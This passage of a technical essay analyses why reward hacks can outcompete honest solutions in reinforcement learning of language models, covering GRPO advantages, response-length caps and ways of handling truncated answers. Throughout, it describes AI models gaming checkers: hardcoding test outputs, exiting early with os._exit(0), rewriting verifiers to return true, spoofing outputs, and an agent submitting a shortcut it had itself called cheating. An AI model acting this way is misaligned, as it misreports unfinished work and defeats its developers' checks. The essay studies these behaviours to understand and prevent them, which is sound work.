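# Why reward hacks cost less than honest solutions: length, effort and budgets in reinforcement learning

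## Outcome rewards and the two ways to earn them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and changing it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models (programs that generate text one token, or word fragment, at a time) rely on it for mathematics, programming and work with software tools, because in those fields a computer can do the scoring, for example by comparing an answer with the known one or running a program's tests. The characteristic failure of this kind of training is reward hacking, in which the model earns the score without doing the task that the score stands for. A program may pass its tests because it is correct, or because the model copied the expected outputs into it or switched the tests off.

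The two routes to the score rarely take the same amount of work. If a test expects a function to return 7 and it returns 6, hard-coding 7 takes one line, while finding out why it returned 6 can take thousands of tokens. Whether this difference matters depends on how training turns scores into changes in the model, and on how its designers limit or penalize long attempts.

### From task to update

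A training task consists of a prompt and a checker. In mathematics, the prompt is a question, and the checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build software tasks. They take a public code repository, pick an issue that was reported and fixed there, and reset the code to its state before the fix. The model receives the old code and the text of the issue. The checker is a set of tests, normally hidden from the model, that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

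An outcome reward depends only on the result of this check. In the simplest case it is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Some outcome rewards give partial credit. For example, *X-Coder* (2026), a work on competitive programming, uses the fraction of tests that pass, and Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, give half a point for code that compiles and three more points if it passes every test. None of these rewards depends on what the model does between the prompt and the result.

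A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In mathematics, it is a single response containing a chain of thought (the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer) and the answer. For an agent, which is a model that works with tools, a rollout is a loop run by a surrounding program called the harness. The harness sends the task to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to open a file or run a test, the harness executes it, adds the output to the history and sends the whole history back. The rollout ends when the model replies without a tool call. The checker runs only then, on whatever the repository contains.

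Training compares many rollouts of the same task. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used way of doing so. The older method that it replaced there trains a second model, about as large as the first, to supply the baseline against which to judge each response. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question (64 in the original work; 8 or 16 is now common) and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of rollout *i* in a group of *G* is

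$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r* stands for the rewards and std for their standard deviation. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. The update then makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, roughly in proportion to its size.

If one rollout passes in a group of eight with pass-or-fail rewards, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the passing rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If six pass, each pass gets +0.58 and each failure −1.73. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards, the strength of the update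 on a task is the group's standard deviation, which is largest when passes and failures split evenly. From solve rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would all pass or all fail. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation. This changes how much each task weighs relative to the others, but it cannot change an advantage's sign.

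The formula has no term for a rollout's length or how it earned its reward, so a hack and an honest solution that pass in the same group get the same advantage. An advantage measures a response only against others to the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, so a hack gains most when all the others fail. A single passing hack among seven failed honest attempts gets the +2.65 above, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

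### Three hacks and the honest path

Gui lists the familiar ways to hack a coding reward: special-casing the test inputs, exiting early with a success status, and modifying or deleting tests.

Special-casing, or hardcoding, means writing code that returns the expected outputs for the test inputs without solving the general problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which this is easy to do. Each task is a folder containing a problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, and the agent may read, edit and run all four. It can write the special cases into its solution or submit a solution that reads the answers from the test file. Some solutions are harder to classify because they brute-force the small inputs and return a fixed guess for the large ones. *EvilGenie* classes these as misaligned but not as reward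 hacking, since they may be a best effort by a model that cannot solve the problem.

An early exit ends the program before the test can fail. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives the standard Python example, in which the solution calls `os._exit(0)` before the testing tool pytest reaches an assertion. An exit code of zero means success, so a checker that uses only the exit code records a pass.

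A model can overwrite tests only if it has write access to them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this situation to two files. One holds a few numbers and a target that the model must reach by arithmetic, and the other holds the function that verifies the result. The model can fill in a correct expression, rewrite the verifier so that it always returns "true", or change the target to something easier. Because arithmetic can be checked exactly, the experimenters could compute a true reward that the model never saw in training. They counted a hack whenever the test passed and the true reward was zero. Most real coding tasks don't allow such an exact count, because nobody has an easy way to compute the true reward.

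An honest solution is inherently longer than a hack. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) gives its agents instructions taken from the OpenHands agent system: restate the problem, get the existing tests running, locate the files most likely at fault, write a script that reproduces the bug, make a small change, run the script and the tests again, and revise until everything passes. Agents follow much the same order in practice. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label agents' turns on 500 real GitHub issues as localising, reproducing, fixing or verifying. With a context window of 128,000 tokens, the median run took 39 to 42 turns for a 30-billion-parameter model and 70 to 74 for a 550-billion-parameter model of the same family. The smaller model solved only about a quarter of the issues,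 so many of its turns did not lead to a solution.

Averages also hide a wide spread in effort. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that solved the same issue, one in 10 steps and the other in 49, with repeated failures and recoveries. Both would receive the same outcome reward. "Honest" here describes what an attempt tries to do, so an honest attempt can fail.

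### Three costs that come apart

People who call reward hacks "cheap" may mean that the hacks are short, are easy to find, or need little thought. A hack can have all three properties or any one of them alone.

Length is the number of tokens or tool calls in the rollout. Of the three measures, it is the only one that a response cap, a length penalty or a limit on tool calls affects directly. An early exit or a verifier that always returns "true" takes a line or two of code.

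Most of the work of finding a hack happens outside the rollout that uses it. Training cannot reinforce a response that the model never samples, however short. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on their two-file task, and only two learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. They then took the models that had not hacked and first trained them on worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. After that, hacking in two of the larger models peaked at 80 to 90% during reinforcement learning, while two smaller ones stayed below 20% and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all. Most likely, the examples made hacks probable enough to appear among the sampled rollouts, without making them any shorter.

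Wu and Tang gave two small models write access to the test function on medium and hard programming problems and tracked their behavior during training. The models rewrote the tests from the first steps, but with assertions that their own solutions then failed. After about ten steps they went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, now with print statements, which cannot fail, and this became their main strategy. The pattern recurred with five random seeds. The rewritten tests were short throughout, but the models needed about 25 training steps to find a version that worked.

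Search can also take place within a single attempt. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) hid the solution to a word game in a file system and let models play ten games in a row with full memory. The models that hacked often needed several games to discover the file, and afterwards almost always used it. Gui found that coding agents usually began with an honest attempt and, once it stalled, searched the repository's version history for the official fix, then its raw storage, then the whole disk. He had cleared the environment of leaks, so there was nothing to find. Because such a search can take many tool calls, a hack is not guaranteed to be short.

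Needed reasoning is the amount of written reasoning that the answer depends on. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics questions that contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The model still wrote out a plausible derivation and then gave the planted answer. When the experimenters cut the derivation short and forced a reply, the model could often give the rewarded answer after writing only a small part of it. The hack could not be detected from the length of the chain of thought, which developed similarly in hacking and non-hacking models. Such a hack takes as long to write as an honest solution, so a length penalty doesn't favor it until the model also learns to omit the derivation. In a coding task whose faulty checker accepted any program containing the word "else", the smallest model in the study did stop writing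 a chain of thought altogether.

### A running example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any single experiment. They describe a model's attempts at one task, which it sometimes tries to solve and sometimes tries to hack.

| | Attempted hack | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Length as a single response | 100 tokens | typically 4,000 tokens; half finish within 4,000, 90% within 16,000 |
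| Length as an agent | 2 tool calls | typically 40 tool calls |
| Chance of passing | 50% | 60% if it finishes |

The lengths given for the honest solutions are roughly realistic. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 1,683 tokens on grade-school problems, 4,662 on a harder mathematics benchmark and 12,158 on a competition exam. Forty tool calls is close to the lower of the two median turn counts that Fan and colleagues report, although one turn can include more than one call.

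The hack's 50% is more arbitrary, because the chance of passing depends almost entirely on what the model can access. One of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained could overwrite the tests, and it passed by hacking on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Hardcoding almost never passes hidden tests. A manual check of 700 rollouts in *X-Coder* found 60 with a hacking pattern, mostly memorised sample outputs. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other passed because it also contained a correct algorithm. The 50% represents an environment between these extremes, in which some tests are visible or some files are writable.

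Suppose first that attempts can be any length and that length isn't penalised. Every honest attempt then finishes, and the average reward is 0.6 for honest attempts and 0.5 for hacks. If a share *h* of the rollouts in a large group are hacks, the group's average reward is 0.6 − 0.1*h*. Honest attempts score 0.1*h* above that on average, and hacks score 0.1(1 − *h*) below it. With equal numbers of each, both differences are 0.05, or about 0.1 after division by the standard deviation. Training therefore pushes weakly towards the honest path at every step.

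The fortyfold difference in length does not affect this result as long as each rollout has equal weight in the update, which some ways of averaging the training loss do not ensure. The hack earns 5 points of reward per thousand tokens and a typical honest attempt earns 0.15, but GRPO does not divide reward by token count when it computes the advantage.

Honest attempts have only a small advantage, however. If one in six failed to finish, for instance because it hit a length limit, that advantage would disappear.

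The honest path's lead also assumes that the model can do the task. If the honest path succeeded less than 50% of the time, the hack would win on pass rate alone. Something like this happened in Wu and Tang's experiment. When they swapped medium and hard problems for easy and medium ones, one of their two models never returned to hacking, but the other, which solved fewer problems, still did. The fewer correct solutions they let count in each training step, the sooner hacking began. In the running example, the honest path passes more often, so if the hack overtakes it, the reason is the length of honest attempts.

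## How much shorter and easier hacks are

The hack's lengths in the running example, 100 tokens or 2 tool calls, are guesses. Checking them would require hacks and honest solutions by the same model on the same tasks, with token and tool-call counts for each. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects such hacks and solutions for 331 tasks but doesn't report the length of either. Most evidence about the effort gap is therefore indirect and comes from what hacks leave out and how much of a rollout they take up.

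### A one-line edit against a search

The two-file arithmetic task from Khalifa and colleagues is small enough to compare the honest solution and the hack line by line. One of their examples gives the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. An honest answer, 83 − 96/6 − 10, is very short but takes effort to find. There are 24 ways to order the numbers, 64 ways to choose the three operators and five ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions (many of them equivalent). The model has no calculator and must work through the candidates in its chain of thought.

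The hack doesn't require searching for an expression. The instructions require the model to return both files in full, so an honest response copies out the verifier, which has about 15 lines, and adds the expression. A model that overrides the verifier replaces those lines with a function that returns "true" and can leave the expression empty. This makes its answer slightly shorter, probably by one or two hundred tokens. Changing the target to match an expression the model has already computed also avoids the search, but doesn't shorten the answer.

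Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had first trained on worked examples from a stronger model, hacked on 96% of problems in the final evaluation when it always chose the most probable next token, and on 85.0% when it sampled. Its hacks almost always overrode the verifier. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, hacked on about 60% of problems under both settings, always by changing the target and leaving the verifier in place. Both models could have used either edit. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the worked examples taught the larger model a particular exploit as well as a tendency to cheat. Overriding the verifier would have made the smaller model's answers shorter, so models don't necessarily settle on the shortest hack.

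The larger model, too, could learn honest solutions. When the experimenters removed the hacks from its worked examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, it learned to solve about 78% of the problems and hardly hacked. But overriding the verifier guarantees a pass, so the hack also had a higher pass rate than honest solutions. The experiment doesn't show how much the hack's low effort and its reliability each contributed to its success.

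In the published sample responses, the hack also comes late. The 3-billion-parameter model tried three expressions, which came to 29, 163 and 175, and then changed the target to 175. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote that a search of simple combinations had failed, which was wrong for this problem, and then overrode the verifier. OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote the worked examples, also occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. A hack at that point saves only the rest of the search, because the model has already written the failed part. Khalifa and colleagues don't give response lengths, so it is unclear whether the trained models kept writing out a search before most of their hacks. It is quite possible that they did, since Wang and colleagues found that the length of the chain of thought did not reveal hacking.

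When a task is short enough, a hack is barely shorter than an honest solution. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a benchmark of small Python functions, and showed them up to three of the tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that an automated monitor judged to be hacks rose from 3% to 38% for the 7-billion-parameter model. One hack by another model listed two test inputs with their expected outputs in six lines, about as long as an honest function would be. Hardcoding let the model avoid working out the rule but hardly shortened the code.

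On harder problems from the programming site LeetCode, the 7-billion-parameter model's hacking rate reached only 14%. If the effort gap alone determined how often models hack, the rate should be higher on these problems, because honest solutions take more work. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that hacks are also harder to carry out on them.

### What hacks leave out in terminal tasks

*Terminal Wrench* covers more realistic command-line work, such as administering a system, training a model or repairing software. Bercovich and colleagues took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added an instruction to each prompt to look for ways to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 attempts with several models and prompts produced at least one hack on 395 tasks, and a second, more thorough round confirmed 331 of them as hackable. The final collection contains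 3,632 hack trajectories and 2,352 legitimate ones from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

The authors sorted the hacks into eleven overlapping categories. The last column of the table below is inferred from their descriptions, because they didn't measure length.

| Category | Hacks | What the agent does | Likely effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passes the tests with no real logic | Leaves out most of the task |
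| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Fabricates the expected output | Leaves out the computation |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Meets the letter of the specification and violates its intent | Varies with the task |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Reads the verifier's source or an answer key | Adds some reading, then leaves out the computation |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaces or patches system tools or libraries | Adds engineering work |
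| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Uses a trivial method that happens to pass | Leaves out the difficult part |
| Mutable-input tampering | 322 | Changes shared state through a side channel | Adds steps |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Inserts dead code to satisfy a static check | Replaces a requirement with a few lines |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulates timers, counters or scoring | Leaves out the optimisation |

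Hollow implementations appear in 62% of the hacks and are the most likely to be short from beginning to end, because they skip the working logic on which an honest agent spends most of its turns. Output spoofing, which appears in 29% of the hacks, saves work in much the same way. But the hacks average about 1.8 labels each (6,447 labels across eleven categories), so a hollow implementation or spoofed output may be only part of the work. An agent may have to read the verifier before it knows which output to fabricate, or patch a library before a hollow program will pass.

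A hollow implementation that ends a rollout early may save a larger share of the tokens than of the turns. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran one model on samples from six sets of terminal and software tasks. The model averaged between 15 and 44 turns, depending on the set. A run used 117,000 tokens on the set that took 15.7 turns and 446,000 on the set that took 31.5, which is almost four times the tokens for twice the turns. The sets differ in other ways, but this is roughly what one would expect if the count includes the history that the harness sends back at every turn, because later turns would then use more tokens than early ones. The saving in newly written tokens would be smaller, since they don't accumulate in this way.

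The agents that produced these hacks were told to hack, whereas a model in ordinary training has to come across the idea itself. Even so, they found no hack for 1,465 of the 1,860 tasks in the first round, despite an average of more than 21 attempts per task. For most tasks, then, these agents could not readily find an easier alternative to an honest solution.

Of the 6,289 attempts to hack in the second round, 58% were hacks, 19% were legitimate solutions and 23% earned nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its attempts, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bercovich and colleagues don't explain this difference. Claude may have been less inclined to follow the instruction to hack, or solving the task may often have been no harder for it than finding an exploit. If ability is the reason, the gap in effort between hacking and solving depends on the model and the task, and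 it should shrink as the model gets better at the task.

Bercovich and colleagues also tested whether a language model could recognise the hacks. With the agents' full reasoning available, the judge caught 82% of hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With only the tool calls and their outputs, it caught 44%. This is a weak sign that many of the hacks involved a fair amount of activity, because if most had consisted of two or three commands on a task that normally takes dozens, the judge should have caught more of them from the commands alone.

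### One command among hundreds

In longer projects, a hack can be a tiny part of the attempt. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built a benchmark called HackBench from transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. The agents worked on 13 tasks, such as training a model to the best possible score, using only a command line. The benchmark contains 169 transcripts with a hack.

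| Per transcript | Median | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 264 | 357.8 | 22 | 1,901 |
| Hacked commands | 1 | 7.8 | 1 | 383 |
| Hacked share of commands | 0.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 31.5% |

The median transcript has 264 commands, and the median number of hacked commands is one. If that command replaced an honest step of 25 commands, the hack would have shortened the rollout by only about 8%, from 288 commands to 264. Such a hack might still decide whether the agent gets the reward.

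Much of this pattern comes from how Li and colleagues built the benchmark. In preliminary experiments, agents rarely hacked when their instructions prohibited it, and they used only a few types of hack. The researchers therefore had a language model insert hacks into 128 existing transcripts. The model kept the original commands and changed only the later outputs that the hack would have affected, so these transcripts can't show whether hacking shortens a rollout. Only 41 transcripts contain natural hacks, and the statistics don't separate them from the rest.

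The table shows that every transcript in the benchmark has at least 22 commands and that hacked commands make up at most 31.5% of any transcript. Those 41 natural hacks therefore also took up only a minority of the commands in substantial rollouts.

The types of hack on Li and colleagues' list help explain why. An agent that adds the held-out test data to its training data still has to prepare the data and train the model. One that edits the grader to keep the best of several runs instead of averaging them still has to do all the runs. These hacks save the agent from having to find a better method, which may be the hardest part of research, but they save little of the routine work. Other hacks on the list skip most of the work. An agent can write a results file for an experiment it never ran, or present cached predictions from an earlier method as the output of a new one.

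Work on other long tasks also suggests that a hack can be a small part of a long rollout. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a shortcut is often a single command among many turns. It also suggests that such shortcuts are rare when nobody asks for them, since an automated judge labelled only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking. Roth and colleagues measured hacking over a whole series of games partly because it often began only after the agent had accumulated context. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audits 1,300 very long software rollouts, giving an intermediate suspicion score to an agent's first exploratory move towards an exploit and a high score only to a deliberate bypass in the submitted work.

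A hack can also take several moves, and each additional move reduces the effort saved compared with an honest solution. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 trajectories, and 80 of the 314 contained more than one independent episode. The agents often linked exploits together. In the most common sequences, an agent first gained control of something the checker relied on, then used it to influence the source of the reward or to exploit an evaluation that passes by default when a check fails.

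### Hacks that cost more than the task

Ivison and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks with outcome rewards alone. In what they call a light check of its runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they found two hacks that show the difference between skipping a step and adding one.

One task required the agent to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher. The agent instead read the key from the cipher program's internal data. In its chain of thought, it called this cheating and wrote that it had to fix it, but then reasoned that the task did not forbid reading the key and submitted the solution. The agent had already worked out that a proper attack should be possible without the internal data, but the shortcut let it skip the attack itself, which would have taken the most effort.

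In the other case, an agent that was supposed to extract figures from a set of financial documents deleted the originals by mistake. It planned to write a script that would have processed the files, create placeholder documents with the same names, and fill in the results by hand from its earlier analysis. This added to the work it had already done, and the script alone was most of what an honest solution would have needed. By then the agent could no longer solve the task honestly, so it was trying to rescue a failed attempt rather than save effort.

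Both attempted hacks scored 0, so training would not have reinforced them. Two cases from a light check can't show how common either pattern is, but they show that a model may recognise a shortcut as cheating and still submit it, even when it doesn't work.

A weak checker may still take effort to exploit. In the same work, Ivison and colleagues had a language model review 14,601 automatically generated tasks before training. It judged the verifier too weak to enforce a correct solution in 76.4% of them, and found the answer or the tests exposed in another 10.9%. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on an easier version of the benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%, and the researchers think this was probably because the repairs removed shortcuts. But the reviewing model only read the tasks and did not measure how much work an agent would need to find and use a loophole.

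Runs in which an agent hacks after failing to find an honest solution are likely to be the longest of all, because failed attempts tend to take longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents on two benchmarks, and failed runs were longer on average for every agent on both. On one benchmark they were longer by 22, 44 and 74 steps for the three agents. The comparison doesn't involve hacks, but it shows how long an agent may already have worked by the time it gives up on an honest solution. Gui's agents searched for a leaked fix only after their own attempts had stalled, so they would have worked through a failed attempt before starting the search.

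The running example assumed that the model hacks straight away. Keeping its 40-call honest attempt and its 2-call hack, the effort gap changes with the point at which the hack begins:

| Where the hack comes in | Tool calls | Difference from an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, in place of the whole task | 2 | 38 fewer |
| In place of one step that takes 10 calls | 32 | 8 fewer |
| After a 40-call honest attempt has failed | 42 | 2 more |

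Overriding a checker, writing a hollow implementation or fabricating results can keep the whole response short if the model does it at once and doesn't have to work out what the checker will accept. Training on test data, keeping only the best run or reading a cipher's key saves a single step, even if that step matters a lot to the score. Patching system tools, linking several exploits or rebuilding deleted inputs can take more effort than the task itself. The same edit can belong in different rows depending on when the model makes it. Overriding the arithmetic verifier takes one line, but in the sample response it came after a failed search.

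If the 42-call hack passes and earns a positive advantage, training reinforces the 40 calls of failed honest work along with the hack itself.

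## Response caps and truncated answers

The running example has so far let every honest attempt run to its end, but few training runs allow this. Long responses take a lot of computing time, and in many systems the whole batch has to wait for its slowest response, so developers cap response length. *PAEC* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, uses a cap of 3,072 tokens because of limited computing resources. Two projects surveyed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) use 16,000 and 24,000 tokens. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) raised its cap in stages from 40,000 to 80,000. A 100-token hack fits under all of these caps, but an honest solution may not.

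### What happens at the cap

Suppose the cap is 4,000 tokens and an honest attempt needs 5,000. The sampler stops the model in the middle of its chain of thought, before it has written an answer. A mathematics checker has nothing to compare with the reference, and a programming checker gets no code, or a fragment that doesn't run. In both cases the reward is 0, the same as for a wrong answer. The response then gets a negative advantage, and the update makes all of its steps less probable, even if the derivation was correct up to the cutoff.

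The zero also changes the advantages of the other rollouts. Suppose a group of eight has one passing hack and seven honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts finish, two of them with a correct answer, and the other four hit the cap. Three of the eight rollouts pass, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure gets −0.77. If the four capped attempts had had room to finish and two of them had passed, each pass would have got +0.77 and each failure −1.29. The cap therefore lowered the advantage of two attempts that would have passed from +0.77 to −0.77, and raised the hack's from +0.77 to +1.29.

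Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, measured how often a length cap makes correct responses fail. They took responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with an 8,000-token limit, cut them off at 4,000 tokens and ran the same checker again. About 29% of the originally correct responses failed. Most of these had lost only the boxed final answer or the last steps of an otherwise correct derivation.

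A truncated response would often have failed anyway. *MiniMax-M1* reports that when the cap was extended, wrong responses lengthened much faster than correct ones and often reached the limit first. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely used variant of GRPO for long responses, reports that excessively long samples often contain gibberish and repeated words. A reward of 0 is correct for such samples.

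### Expected reward under a cap

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, derive what a model can gain under a cap. Let *T* be the cap, *y* a response to a given task, |*y*| its length and *r* its reward, which is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. Since every response longer than *T* earns 0, only finished responses contribute to the average, and it splits into two factors:

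$$E[r] = P(|y| \le T) \times P(r = 1 \mid |y| \le T)$$

The expected reward is the probability of finishing times the probability of passing given that the response finishes. He et al. conclude that a model can improve its training accuracy by finishing more often or by answering better when it does finish. They study honest reasoning in mathematics and code, but their derivation doesn't depend on how a response passes, so it also holds for hacks. A 100-token hack finishes under any practical cap, so its probability of finishing is 1 and its expected reward equals its pass rate.

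With the pass rates of the running example, the formula gives:

| Cap | Honest attempts that finish | Expected reward, honest | Expected reward, hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 16,000 tokens | 90% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Break-even | 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 tokens | 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The hack overtakes the honest solution once fewer than 83% (0.50/0.60) of honest attempts finish. The example gives only two points of the length distribution. If the lengths follow a lognormal curve through those points, a reasonable guess for a quantity with a long upper tail, the break-even cap is about 11,400 tokens, almost three times the length of the median honest attempt. A cap of twice the median would probably seem generous to a developer, but the hack would already be ahead.

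The break-even share is the hack's pass rate divided by the honest pass rate. If the hack passed only 30% of the time, honest attempts would still pass more often until half of them hit the cap. If the hack passed on 96% of tasks, like the trained model that overwrote its verifier in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, it would pass more often than honest attempts even without a cap. A cap therefore puts the hack ahead only when honest attempts would otherwise pass more often, by a margin small enough for truncation to erase.

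A cap also strengthens the first hack in training, because a hack gains most when every other rollout in its group fails. Without a cap, each honest attempt fails with a probability of 0.4, and all seven fail 0.16% of the time. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, each fails with a probability of 0.7, and all seven fail 8% of the time. A rare hack that works is then about fifty times more likely to get the maximum reinforcement.

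These figures assume that long honest attempts are as likely to be right as short ones. If long attempts fail more often, as the report on *MiniMax-M1* suggests, the cap mostly removes attempts that would have received no reward anyway. In the extreme case, where every correct solution is shorter than every wrong one, the cap would not reduce the honest reward until fewer than 60% of attempts finished, and the hack would earn more only below 50%. In general, the hack earns more when the cap cuts off over one sixth of correct solutions. The 29% that Wang, Yu and colleagues measured is well above this and would reduce the honest reward from 0.60 to 0.43, although their model, tasks and caps differ from those in the example.

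The other assumption is that the model starts hacking right away. If it tries a hack only after a 4,000-token search, the cap cuts off the hack just as it cuts off an honest solution. A cap helps only hacks that begin early enough to finish, so it should also favor models that skip the search over models that hack as a last resort.

### Honest solutions get shorter as well

Training changes the share of honest attempts that finish, because it changes how long they are. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a cap of 8,000 tokens, and about 40% of its responses hit the cap at first. Over the first 100 steps its training accuracy rose, mainly because far fewer responses were too long. The accuracy of the finished responses fell sharply over the same steps and then rose slowly. Part of that fall may have come from attempts at harder problems starting to finish, but the pattern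 at least suggests that the model learned to finish before it learned to answer better.

Wang, Yu and colleagues isolated this effect by training their model with plain GRPO, a cap of 4,000 tokens and a reward for correctness alone. On five mathematics benchmarks, its average response shortened from 5,118 to 3,775 tokens, about as much as with methods that explicitly reward brevity, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 52.4% to 53.6%. On three general reasoning benchmarks, responses shortened by 43% and accuracy fell by about a point. These figures come from the best checkpoint. Later in training, accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks became unstable and declined, which the researchers attribute to sound reasoning receiving zero reward when it was truncated.

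In the running example, if the model adapted by learning to finish 90% of its honest attempts within 4,000 tokens and still passed 60% of those, honest work would again earn 0.54. But learning to reason in fewer tokens seems to reduce accuracy at first. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that lost accuracy when it first had to fit its reasoning into 8,000 tokens and needed between 1,000 and 2,000 steps to recover. When the developers raised the cap to 16,000, its average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 55% to 62%. During the recovery, a model that could also hack would already have had a short response that finished every time.

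*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports an extreme case of shortening in a model trained to say which of two research ideas was better, with a reward for the right label in the right format. Near step 24,000 its responses became very long and its reward dropped sharply. The model then stopped reasoning and wrote only the format and the label. Its responses stayed at nine tokens, and the reward recovered to its earlier level. The long responses could have lost reward by hitting a cap or by degenerating into nonsense, and the episode doesn't show which. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking, but that depends on whether reasoning was part of the intended task, since the nine-token answers were apparently right about as often as the earlier answers with reasoning.

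### Punishing, filtering and masking

The main alternatives to treating a truncated response as a wrong answer are to remove it from the update, to remove it from the group average as well, and to replace the sudden cut-off with a gradual one. Their designers wanted stable training and better accuracy, but each method also makes training favor short hacks more or less relative to honest work.

The table shows the effect in the running example, with a cap of 4,000 tokens and equal numbers of hacks and honest attempts. Each entry is the average advantage before dividing by the standard deviation.

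| Truncated responses | Hacks | Honest, finished | Honest, truncated | All honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get reward 0 | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Get advantage 0 but count in the average | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Get advantage 0 and don't count | −0.03 | +0.07 | 0 | +0.03 |

If truncated responses get a reward of 0, training pushes towards hacks and away from honest attempts as a whole. If they get an advantage of 0 but their zero rewards still lower the average, every finished response is reinforced, and hacks gain exactly as much per attempt as honest work. Honest attempts regain the lead they had without a cap only if truncated responses are removed completely, and that lead is weaker because half of the honest attempts contribute nothing.

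He and colleagues tested these three settings on mathematics and code with groups of 16 and a cap of 8,000 tokens. When truncated responses received a reward of 0, their share fell and overall training accuracy rose. When truncated responses were exempt from the update but still counted in the average, overall accuracy also rose, but the truncated share fell less. Removing them completely made the finished responses more accurate, as intended, but the truncated share climbed steadily and overall accuracy declined.

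He and colleagues regard this last result as a form of reward hacking. Complete removal probably makes the update raise accuracy only among finished responses. An attempt that would have failed lowers that accuracy if it finishes but has no effect if it hits the cap, so the setting that puts short hacks at the greatest disadvantage also stops discouraging the model from leaving difficult attempts unfinished. These unfinished attempts earn no reward, so they are not reward hacks in the sense used here, but they exploit the same kind of weakness by being too long instead of too short.

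After training, He and colleagues let all three models use up to 32,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME. The models scored the same, but the one trained with a reward of 0 wrote much shorter responses, so the final recipe uses no mask. The experiment measured accuracy and token use, and the choice is sensible if only those matter. In an environment with an easy hack, it is the worst of the three choices in the table.

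In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including, by default, a truncated response. After GRPO's normalisation, this is equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0. They first tried overlong filtering, which masks truncated responses out of the loss. It raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36% and made training much more stable. Their advantage formula averages over the whole group, so the filtered responses probably still count in the average. If so, a short hack keeps its advantage, while truncated honest work is no longer penalised. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also excludes incomplete responses from training, on the grounds that it is hard to tell whether they were wrong.

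Yu and colleagues then added what they call soft overlong punishment, a term that they add to the correctness reward:

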